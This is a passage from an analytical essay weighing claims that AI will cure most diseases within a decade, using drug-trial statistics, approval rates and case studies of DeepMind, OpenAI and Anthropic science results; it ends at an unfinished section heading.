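Drug development isn't getting faster either. It took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at the trial company IQVIA. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as a median, so half of all drugs took longer. At that pace, a typical drug that enters Phase 1 in late 2026 would reach patients in late 2036, after the decade is over.

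Faster drug design does little to shorten this delay. An analysis by ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, uses older averages of 31 months for the work before human trials and 95 months for the trials themselves. Eliminating the earlier work entirely would therefore save only about a quarter of the time. A thousand AI scientists working in parallel could start more projects, but each drug would still take nearly eight years. To make the process ten times faster, as the compressed century seems to require, AI would have to shorten the trials too.

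### Why Phase 2 matters most

BIO found that Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, had the lowest pass rate in every disease area. This table uses the 2014–2023 rates as a baseline and shows how the overall chance of approval would change if AI improved only one stage.

| Stage improved | Half of its failures avoided | All of its failures avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% |
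| Phase 1 | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Phase 2 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| Phase 3 | 9.4% | 12.1% |
| Regulator's review | 6.9% | 7.2% |

Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, 53 fail there and another 34 fail in Phase 2. Phase 2 still has the most room for improvement, since 72% of the drugs that reach it fail. Eliminating every Phase 2 failure would multiply approvals by about 3.6 if companies started the same number of drugs. A tenfold increase from the same number would need an overall success rate of 67%, or roughly 90% at each of the four stages.

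AI has so far helped most in Phase 1 trials. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that over the latest three years, 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase 2, the AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample was fairly small, and success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before. Jayatunga's earlier count showed the same pattern.

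Combining a 75% pass rate in Phase 1 with Norstella's figures for the later stages gives an overall success rate of 10.6%. Dubach (2026), in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, similarly estimates 9 to 18% from Jayatunga's results and calls that "an improvement, not a revolution". Patients would still benefit greatly, since companies could get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials.

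### What ten years of approvals would yield

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) main drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, close to its ten-year average of 47, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The FDA's two centres that approve new medicines approved 58 in total. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide that year, 30 of them only in China.

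Nobody knows exactly how many diseases there are. The Audacious Project's *Every Cure* (2024), a funding pitch for a non-profit that looks for new uses for old drugs, lists about 18,500 recognised diseases, about 4,000 of which have an FDA-approved treatment. That would leave about 14,500 without one. These figures are rough, and the same page gives 4,000 as the number of approved drugs, so someone may have confused the two counts. For rare diseases alone, Pink Sheet's *6,000, 7,000, 10,000?* found that official bodies and companies gave totals anywhere from 6,000 to 10,000. Totals can differ because a disease with several genetic causes can be counted as one disease or as many.

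The next table uses the 14,500 figure and assumes, very generously, that every new drug is the first treatment for a different disease. The lower percentage in each row is based on the US rate and the higher one on the worldwide rate.

| Rate of approval | New drugs in ten years, US | New drugs in ten years, worldwide | Untreated diseases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 580 | 790 | 4–5% |
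| Three times today's | 1,740 | 2,370 | 12–16% |
| Ten times today's | 5,800 | 7,900 | 40–54% |

Reaching all 14,500 in ten years would take 1,450 new drugs a year, 25 times the US total for 2025.

Real approvals are much less evenly spread. Five of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were for types of non-small-cell lung cancer, which already had many treatments. Another was the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a serious condition affecting the heart and muscles. Only 20 of the 46 worked in a new way. From 1983 to 2022, US regulators approved drugs for 392 rare diseases under a law meant to encourage such drugs, or about ten diseases a year. The pace has picked up since the 1980s, but even 100 a year would cover only about 1,000 in a decade. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024) says there are up to 10,000 rare diseases and only 5% have an approved treatment.

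Much of the decade's output of new drugs is already in trials. Based on the drugs now in late-stage trials and past success rates, the IQVIA Institute forecasts 70 to 80 new drugs a year worldwide over the next five years, roughly today's rate. If the forecast is right, reaching ten times today's total by the end of 2035 would require about 1,500 new drugs a year from 2031, or 19 times the 2025 figure. Even tripling the total would require five times the 2025 rate in those years.

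A single drug can treat several diseases, so counting new drugs can understate progress. If new drugs arrived at ten times today's US rate, each would have to treat an average of only two and a half untreated diseases to cover all 14,500 within a decade. Existing drugs might also help, since those that doctors have prescribed for years can often skip the early safety tests. Every Cure uses AI to score about 74 million combinations of a drug and a disease, but it aims to find treatments for 15 to 25 diseases by 2030. Even if better-funded projects did ten times as well, most of the 14,500 diseases would remain untreated.

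The number of diseases is also a poor guide to the number of sick people. Every Cure's *Unlocking the hidden potential of existing drugs to save lives* estimates that over 300 million people, less than 4% of the world's population, have a disease with no approved treatment. Heart disease, stroke and cancer kill far more people than most of these diseases combined. A few dozen very good drugs for common illnesses could do more for human health than thousands of drugs for rare ones, though they would still leave Hassabis far from ending "all disease".

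### Unknown causes and misleading tests

Designing molecules faster does not tell drug designers which targets matter enough or what unforeseen harm a drug might do. Lowe, the medicinal chemist, has long blamed most failures in trials on not knowing these two things. Companies spent two decades on drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, before regulators approved some that slow the decline modestly.

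AI could help researchers choose better drug targets. Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to go from Phase 1 to approval when human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. AI systems can search genetic data for more of these links. If they could raise every drug's chance of success to that of drugs with genetic support, approvals might more than double.

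Insilico used AI to choose rentosertib's target, and the drug's early results in patients are encouraging. But Roland found that the developers of most of the AI-enabled drugs in the IQVIA sample used AI to design a molecule, usually for a target that biologists already knew. So the optimists' best idea, using AI to choose targets, has hardly been tested yet, and the ordinary Phase 2 results provide little evidence about it.

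Data on many diseases is also scarce. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 solved protein structures, but no archive records the causes of that many diseases. For a disorder with only fifty known patients, even a perfect program might have too little data to learn from. AI could suggest experiments, but researchers would still have to wait for the results.

Researchers first test possible treatments in cells and animals, but many drugs that cured cancers in mice later failed in people. Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that more testing will fix this. In 2012 he and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemists had become far faster at making and testing molecules. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law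 (the steady improvement of computer chips).

Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in a 2016 paper that modelled drug discovery as a search in which researchers choose candidates by their score on an imperfect test. Screening molecules in mice that respond differently from patients, for example, mostly finds molecules that work in mice. In the model, a 0.1 drop in the correlation between the test and the result in patients could cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of candidates tested.

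Their model also supports the optimists. If AI raised the correlation by 0.1, that improvement might help as much as testing ten or a hundred times as many molecules. This is why Hassabis and others want to build a virtual cell, a program that predicts how a living cell responds to a drug or a genetic change, and eventually models of whole organs.

Early virtual cells were disappointing. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared several deep-learning models that predict what happens in a cell when researchers alter its genes. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding up the effects of changing each gene alone. Newer models may have improved on these results. But to replace animal tests, a virtual cell would also have to predict what happens in a whole body, where a drug can help one organ and damage another. Researchers could check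 such a model only by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients.

### Waiting for results and finding patients

Some outcomes take years to appear. To learn whether a pill taken at 60 prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to follow people until some of those on the placebo develop it, and AI can't make the disease develop sooner.

AI might find earlier signs of whether a treatment works. Researchers testing HIV drugs don't have to wait to see who dies, because the amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether a drug is working. If every disease had a sign that reliable, trials could be much shorter. But relying on a misleading sign can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, more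 people died on the drugs than on the placebo. A new sign needs at least one long trial to show that it predicts what patients care about, and for a slow disease, that trial could take most of the decade.

Companies also have to enrol patients in their trials. This took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 months in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials, even though companies were already using AI to identify suitable people. AI can search medical records quickly, but somebody still has to persuade patients to take part, examine them and see them regularly, which busy hospitals struggle to do. With ten times as many drugs in trials, companies would also compete for many of the same patients.

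Choosing the right patients might help more than finding them faster. BIO reported that drugs had higher success rates at every stage when companies used a biological marker, such as a particular mutation, to select patients. About 26% of these drugs went from Phase 1 to approval, compared with 8% of the rest. Companies probably use markers most often when they already understand the disease well, which would explain part of the difference.

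Amodei's argument about small trials also has a limit. A trial with 25 patients in each group may be enough to show that a very effective drug works, but it reveals little about rare side effects. If nobody who takes a drug in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of people who took it. If 50 people took the drug and none died, it could still kill 6% of patients. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people. Such a risk may not matter to someone dying of cancer, but it matters a great deal for a pill that millions of healthy people would take to prevent disease. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine worked extremely well, and its main trial still enrolled about 44,000 people.

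### Manufacturing, approval, cost and access

Doctors in Philadelphia have produced a treatment for a disease with one known patient. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a genetic disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood. Within about six months, his doctors and their collaborators designed a gene-editing therapy for his exact mutation, made it and gave it to him. He improved, though he still needed other treatment. A similar method might work for hundreds of inherited liver diseases, with only a small part of the therapy changed each time. This is among the best evidence for the optimists, but AI contributed little to the speed, which came mostly from gene editing and from many organisations dropping other work to help.

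Making such a therapy for every patient would be more difficult. Each batch needs its own safety checks, and the editing tools have to reach the right cells, which is fairly easy in the liver but much harder in the brain. Better software could help design the delivery particles and plan production, but companies would still have to build factories and train staff, which usually takes years.

Regulators have been trying to remove their own delays. BioSpace's *From Awareness to Acceleration* reports that in November 2025 the FDA introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for rare diseases where a randomised trial isn't feasible. The agency also has a new voucher meant to cut its review from 10–12 months to one or two. The first action under the voucher helped bring back an old antibiotic, which was useful but didn't test how the agency would handle a complicated new drug.

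The voucher can save at most about eleven months of a ten-year process, and 92% of drugs already pass this stage. The trials that the rules require take far more time. If regulators approved drugs on less evidence, patients would get them sooner but would also get more drugs that didn't work. If AI became good enough at predicting a drug's effects in people, regulators might reasonably ask for smaller trials, but they would first need to see many of its predictions come true, which would take years.

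Trials also account for 69% of research and development costs, according to ASPE. At The Audacious Project's figure of $1–2 billion for each new drug, treatments for 14,500 diseases would cost between $14.5 trillion and $29 trillion. The cost per drug includes failures, so AI could reduce it considerably by making drugs more likely to succeed. But a company will not spend the money on a disease with fifty patients if it has no realistic chance of earning back even a tenth of it. *Clinical Development Landscape and Characteristics of Rare Diseases in the U.S* (2026) found that in 2025, companies obtained special FDA designations for drugs against 67 rare diseases that had no approved treatment, less than 1% of the untreated total.

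Approval in one country doesn't make a drug available elsewhere. EFPIA's *Regulatory Approval Indicator* (2026), from the European drug industry's trade association, reports that the share of each year's FDA-approved drugs also approved in Europe fell from 77% for 2021 to 38% for 2025. Part of the fall is probably because companies have had less time to apply in Europe for the newest drugs. Still, many of the drugs in the approval table above would not reach most of the world's patients by 2035. AI might lower the cost of developing a drug, but the price patients pay also depends on patents, competition and governments.

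### How likely each version is

The claim about drug design has perhaps a better than even chance of coming true. IsoDDE improved a great deal on AlphaFold 3 in under two years, and designers can find out whether a molecule binds without waiting for results from patients. The main difficulty is that the claim covers "almost any disease", and some known targets sit deep in the brain or have no pocket where a drug can attach. Dubach quotes Hassabis as saying that drug design will need "half a dozen more breakthroughs of that magnitude" after AlphaFold. However, several teams could be working on those breakthroughs at once, and AI can improve a lot in nine years.

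Trials would have to go almost impossibly well for nearly every disease to have an approved treatment within a decade. Suppose powerful AI arrives in 2027 and needs only a year to find the causes of the untreated diseases and design drugs for them. Suppose also that laboratory and animal tests take one more year, companies complete all three phases of trials in three years, and regulators take two months. The first approvals would come in early 2033, leaving less than three years to approve drugs for 14,500 diseases. That would take around 5,000 approvals a year, more than 80 times the 2025 rate. Many of the 4,000 diseases that already have a treatment would also need a better one, since a drug that helps only a little would not be enough. The chance of all this happening is well under 1%.

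Amodei's weaker prediction about "most" diseases looks possible only if nearly everything goes right. Half of 18,500 is 9,250, so at least 5,250 untreated diseases would need a treatment. The tenfold rate would yield 5,800 new drugs in the US over ten years, which would be enough if each drug treated a different untreated disease. These figures are also for treatments, while Amodei spoke of cures. If he meant the diseases that cause most deaths, his prediction is easier to believe, although heart failure and advanced cancers are among the hardest diseases to cure.

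There is practically no chance that every disease will have a cure or preventive measure by 2035. Even if each of 18,500 diseases independently had a 99.9% chance of being cured by then, the probability of curing them all would be about one in a hundred million. One discovery could cure many diseases, so the chances are not really independent and the true probability could be higher. But nobody has given a reason to put the chance at 99.9% for pancreatic cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Doctors could also hardly know by 2035 that a new preventive treatment had worked against the illnesses of old age.

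## Whether success with proteins predicts the benefits of AGI

Premise 3 of the argument from AlphaFold is that more general systems will bring similar benefits in many fields besides medicine. AlphaFold alone supports this premise only modestly, since DeepMind chose proteins partly because the problem suited its methods. General-purpose models have provided better evidence since 2025, above all in mathematics, where a computer can check much of their work. But some of the benefits people hope for from AGI, such as an end to scarcity, depend on politics as well as science.

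### What makes a problem suitable for AI

In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis explains that DeepMind chooses scientific problems by the three criteria he gave in his Nobel lecture: a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a good simulator.

Protein structure prediction met all three criteria. Hassabis often describes the objective as minimising free energy, which is how physicists explain folding, but AlphaFold 2 learned by matching known structures. The supply of data was the weakest point. Hassabis calls the known structures "just about enough". In the conversation that McDowell published, he told the Stanford audience that most people had expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms.

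Hassabis thinks many other problems should be similar because most things in nature, from cells to mountains to the orbits of planets, have stable structures that developed and survived over time. In his view, this leaves patterns that a neural network can learn. He cites video models as further evidence, since they have learned from footage alone how liquids flow and how glass reflects light. If he is right, AI could eventually model a great deal of physics and biology. His theory is less helpful for human societies, where people change their behaviour when they hear a prediction about it.

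The table compares proteins with four other problems.

| Problem | Possible solutions | Objective | Data or simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | vast | match the measured shape | barely enough data |
| Weather forecasting | vast | match the weather that follows | decades of records and good simulators |
| New materials | vast | clear for stability, much less so for usefulness | good for stability, poor for manufacturing |
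| The cause of Alzheimer's disease | vast, but hard to list | no quick way to score an answer | patchy data, no good simulator |
| Poverty | vast, but hard to list | people disagree about it | few experiments, unreliable simulators |

Weather forecasting suits AI even better than protein structure prediction does, because meteorologists find out within days how wrong each forecast was. For new materials, physicists can calculate roughly whether a crystal would be stable, but not whether a factory could make it cheaply or whether anyone would want it.

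Suppose a program suggested that a particular kind of inflammation causes Alzheimer's disease. No calculation on existing data could reliably score that answer. Only a long trial in people could test it, so the program would have very few results to learn from.

Poverty is even harder, because voters disagree about what they would give up to reduce it, and no simulator can reliably predict how a new tax would affect a whole country. Lack of knowledge is also only part of the problem. In many randomised trials, economists have found that giving cash to poor families usually leaves them better off, yet most governments give far less than it would take to end extreme poverty.

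AI can still help with parts of a problem like this. In 2020, Togo's government used machine learning on mobile phone records to find people who needed emergency cash. That task had a clear objective and plenty of data, but the government had to decide to hand out the money.

### DeepMind's other science projects

AlphaFold is the best known of DeepMind's many science projects. Describing what makes a problem suitable for AI, Hassabis told Manyika that "all of the problems we try to work on have those characteristics". Even DeepMind's full record would therefore show only how AI does on problems chosen to suit it.

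Weather forecasting is the strongest of the other examples. In *Science* in 2023, DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, and took less than a minute to forecast ten days of weather. A later model, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts, and it beat the European centre's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures. DeepMind made these comparisons itself, using past weather, but the European centre has since started using its own AI model daily, which suggests that its forecasters find the approach reliable. Physics-based methods are still needed, since they helped to produce the records from which the AI models learned.

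DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion solved a narrower problem. Physicists at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne use 19 magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber. DeepMind trained a program in a simulator to control the coils. When the physicists ran it on the real machine, it held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate blobs at once. DeepMind and the physicists published the results in *Nature* in 2022. A fusion power station must also produce more energy than it uses, at a price people will pay, and the experiment addressed neither problem.

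AlphaGenome reads up to a million DNA letters at a time and predicts how a change in them affects the activity of genes. In a 2025 preprint, DeepMind reported that it matched or beat the best outside models on 24 of 26 tests of the effects of mutations, using laboratory data that other scientists had collected. It helps biologists choose which of many mutations to study first. But it predicts what happens inside cells, not whether a person will become ill, and it is less reliable when the mutation is far from the gene it affects.

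Chemists have disputed DeepMind's claims about materials. In 2023 the company announced that its GNoME program had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising, and compared this to nearly 800 years of knowledge. DeepMind checked the crystals' stability with standard quantum calculations, and outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

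A robotic laboratory in Berkeley had meanwhile reported making 41 new materials, some with the help of DeepMind's data. Another group of chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the laboratory's results and concluded that it had made no new materials. DeepMind stood by its own paper. The paper's stability calculations may well be sound, but GNoME did well on an objective that a program could calculate, and chemists also cared about objectives that it couldn't.

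DeepMind Health worked most directly with patients but achieved the least. It built Streams, an app that alerted doctors at London's Royal Free Hospital to possible kidney injury. The app used a standard National Health Service formula rather than AI. The hospital gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law. An evaluation led by University College London found that the share of kidney injuries staff missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3% after the app was introduced, but it found no clear improvement in how many patients recovered. Google later took over the health team and shut the app down.

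The health team also worked with Moorfields Eye Hospital to build a program that recommended the right urgency of referral from eye scans about 94% of the time, as often as leading specialists. The test used past scans, so the program's recommendations could not affect patients' sight.

### How much one success should count

A reader can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far AlphaFold should change their mind. They start with the odds of one hypothesis against another, then multiply those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

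Suppose a reader is undecided about whether AI is broadly useful in science or useful only in a few lucky cases. Suppose also that a project like AlphaFold has a 20% chance of a major success under the first hypothesis and a 2% chance under the second. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that projects succeed or fail independently.

If DeepMind had chosen one problem at random and solved it, the evidence would be ten times as likely under the broad hypothesis. The odds would go from 1:1 to 10:1, which is a probability of 91%. But suppose the laboratory tried 20 problems and the reader hears only about the best result. The chance of at least one success is

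1 − 0.80²⁰ = 98.8% if AI is broadly useful, and 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2% if it is not.

The evidence is now only about three times as likely under the broad hypothesis as under the alternative, so the reader should be 75% confident in the broad hypothesis. The table gives other cases.

| What the reader learns | Chance if broadly useful | Chance if rarely useful | Confidence that AI is broadly useful |
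|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen problem solved | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| At least one of 20 solved | 98.8% | 33.2% | 75% |
| At least one of 100 solved | nearly 100% | 86.7% | 54% |
| Exactly one of 20 solved | 5.8% | 27.2% | 17% |
| Exactly two of 20 solved | 13.7% | 5.3% | 72% |

In the last two rows, learning that the other 19 projects had failed would leave the reader less confident than before hearing of AlphaFold, while one more success would largely restore that confidence. On these numbers, the conclusion depends heavily on whether weather forecasting counts as a second major success, which seems reasonable.

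AlphaFold's success also owed less to luck than this example implies. Hassabis had identified protein folding as an important problem when he was a student, and DeepMind entered a public contest in 2018, two years before its great success. A company that ran a hundred secret projects and publicized only the best would not have behaved this way. Still, the calculation is about problems like those DeepMind chose, so it provides almost no evidence about whether AGI could reduce poverty, and only a little about whether it could find the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

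### What Google's general-purpose systems have done

Results from general-purpose models bear on premise 3 more directly than AlphaFold does. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to improve computer programs. A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes changes, the system keeps the versions that score best, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Anyone can check this with algebra. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The mathematician Terence Tao and others later worked with DeepMind on a larger set and again found some improvements. Google says the system also recovered 0.7%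 of its worldwide computing power through better scheduling, but outsiders can't verify that figure. AlphaEvolve is much more general than AlphaFold, but it still needs problems whose answers can be scored automatically.

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini agents that read scientific papers and propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz at Stanford University asked it for drugs that might treat liver scarring and tested its suggestions on laboratory-grown liver tissue. Two of its three suggestions worked, while neither of the two drugs he had chosen himself did. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five drugs, and nobody has yet shown that the two would help patients.

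The co-scientist's most famous result is harder to judge. José Penadés of Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before his team published the answer, he asked the co-scientist the same question, and within two days it ranked first the hypothesis his experiments had already confirmed. But the system had access to an earlier paper by his team that contained an important part of the answer, so it had less to work out than the first reports implied.

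Google DeepMind has applied a similar idea to mathematics with its AI co-mathematician, which is meant to assist researchers throughout a project, while the researchers judge its arguments. But the largest public record of AI mathematics comes from OpenAI.

### The mathematics OpenAI published in October 2026

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, all produced with an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. That is about 9% of the problems, and some of the results are only partial progress. Still, giving the number of problems attempted is far more informative than listing only the successes. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and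 theoretical computer science*, it did not say how many problems it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) pointed out.

A computer has checked some of the new proofs. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others.

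Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the failed attempts. The company says one prompt to one AI agent produced nearly every paper, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model. Engadget also says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

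Even after Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the equations for fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Anders Hansen of Cambridge University and his colleagues then found that the Lean code and the written paper did not contain the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution.

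Outside experts have examined a later result more closely. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists convened by the company checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted the proof on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The proof builds on the methods of a researcher named Balaban. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

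Witten's remark supports DeepMind's founding idea, because it suggests that a shortage of skilled people had delayed the answer by decades. He also doubts that the proof will change how physicists work. The other half of the problem, about the masses of particles, has no earlier programme for an AI to build on, and he guesses that a solution to that half is far off.

In a similar claim, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. Reports differ on how far outsiders have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified it, while Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*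 says nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code states the real problem. James Maynard of Oxford University put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

Together, these results support premise 3 much more strongly than AlphaFold does. DeepMind needed years and a specialised design to solve one problem, whereas OpenAI's model worked across number theory, geometry, algebra and mathematical physics. Early in 2026, Hassabis thought AI still lacked the creativity to come up with a meaningful conjecture. Because the questions were so specialised, some mathematicians now suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of them itself, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

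Mathematics also fits Hassabis's criteria unusually well. There are countless possible proofs, Lean can check whether each one is correct, and a model can practise without limit and without waiting for experiments. Success in mathematics is good evidence that general systems will do well wherever a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about biology, where progress still has to wait for laboratory tests, however many good ideas a model produces.

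### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic provided a test in biology on 23 September 2026, when it announced that Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

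Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for writing and coding and had shared important results with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied this. The company said it did not train Claude on users' conversations, its biologists could not see them, and it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

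Both accounts could be true, because two groups can find the same pattern in public databases. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Outsiders can't easily settle this without seeing the training data and the agents' full records. OpenAI faced a similar complaint over its fluid-flow proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, and the company denied it.

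Premise 3 depends less on who gets the credit than on what the system does, which nobody yet knows. Anthropic's scientists did some laboratory experiments but have not shown that it edits genes, and no journal had reviewed the work when the dispute began. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called it "genuinely intriguing". Even if Mestre is right, Claude found in a day something that a specialist team thought worth years of study, provided it did so without the team's help. That would help speed up the search for leads, but it is a long way from a new treatment.

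### From scientific results to abundance

Hassabis hopes that by 2050 people will live in "radical abundance". He told the Stanford audience that AI could help people use the resources of the whole solar system, and that this would remove the scarcity on which every existing economic system depends. These hopes go well beyond AlphaFold, which gave biologists information. Everyone can use the same protein structure from a database at almost no extra cost, but people can't share land, electricity or a doctor's time in the same way.

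Farmers already grow enough food to feed everyone, yet the United Nations estimates that about 670 million people went hungry in 2024. War, poverty and bad government keep food from many of them. An AGI that doubled harvests would help some of these people by making food cheaper, but it would not by itself get food to people cut off by war.

Some scientific benefits do spread widely. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, made partly with a Google AI model, to help them decide when to plant. The model made the forecasts more accurate, and the government delivered them because it had an interest in helping its farmers. At Stanford, Hassabis described a similar case, in which DeepMind worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit, so that the initiative's researchers could start from AlphaFold's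 structures and go straight to looking for drugs. The researchers still need outside funding for trials, since patients can't pay for them.

Hassabis agrees that abundance won't automatically be shared. He said at Stanford that it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit from AGI, then asked, "but how's that going to be done?" He had no answer yet and called for economists to work on one urgently. AGI could make fair distribution harder. Workers have often won a share of new wealth because employers needed them, and they would lose much of that bargaining power if AGI could do their jobs.

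## Whether the scientific benefits require AGI

Anyone who wants AGI for its scientific benefits has to explain why people couldn't get them from something less dangerous. AlphaFold is an awkward example because it is narrow AI. It is relevant to premise 2, that a programme aimed at general intelligence made AlphaFold possible, and to premise 4, that the benefits need general systems. DeepMind's pursuit of AGI certainly helped it build AlphaFold, but other researchers would probably have managed something similar some years later. Premise 4 is believable if it means that AGI would bring the benefits sooner, but nobody has shown that people could never find the same cures without it.

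### What AlphaFold owed to the pursuit of AGI

Hassabis first heard of protein folding in the 1990s from a fellow student at Cambridge who was obsessed with it. He thought even then that the problem would suit AI one day. In a 2026 interview with Cleo Abram for her series Huge Conversations, he said AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was "the signal that we were ready" to take on science. He told the University of Cambridge much the same, saying DeepMind's techniques were by then "mature enough" to use outside games. A laboratory without that recent success might have waited longer to try protein folding or given up sooner.

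Google's money also helped. Training AlphaFold 2 took only about eleven days on a modest number of chips, so the money probably mattered more for paying salaries and testing designs that didn't work. Few companies would have paid for years of work on a problem with no obvious product.

AlphaFold owed less to DeepMind's own methods than the story about AlphaGo suggests. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that experimenters had already solved, whereas AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and searched through possible moves. AlphaFold 2's central technique, attention, came from research on machine translation. In 2017, Google researchers outside DeepMind made attention the basis of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

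AlphaFold went against DeepMind's work on general intelligence in one respect, because the team built specialist knowledge into it. Hassabis told Abram that the "Zero" in AlphaZero, which DeepMind built after AlphaGo, referred to removing all human knowledge of the game except its rules. In an interview excerpted by Swyx Mixtape, he said solving protein folding took many innovations, including some hard-coded constraints on things like the angles between chemical bonds. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry and had worked on protein simulations before he joined DeepMind.

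### RoseTTAFold, the university version

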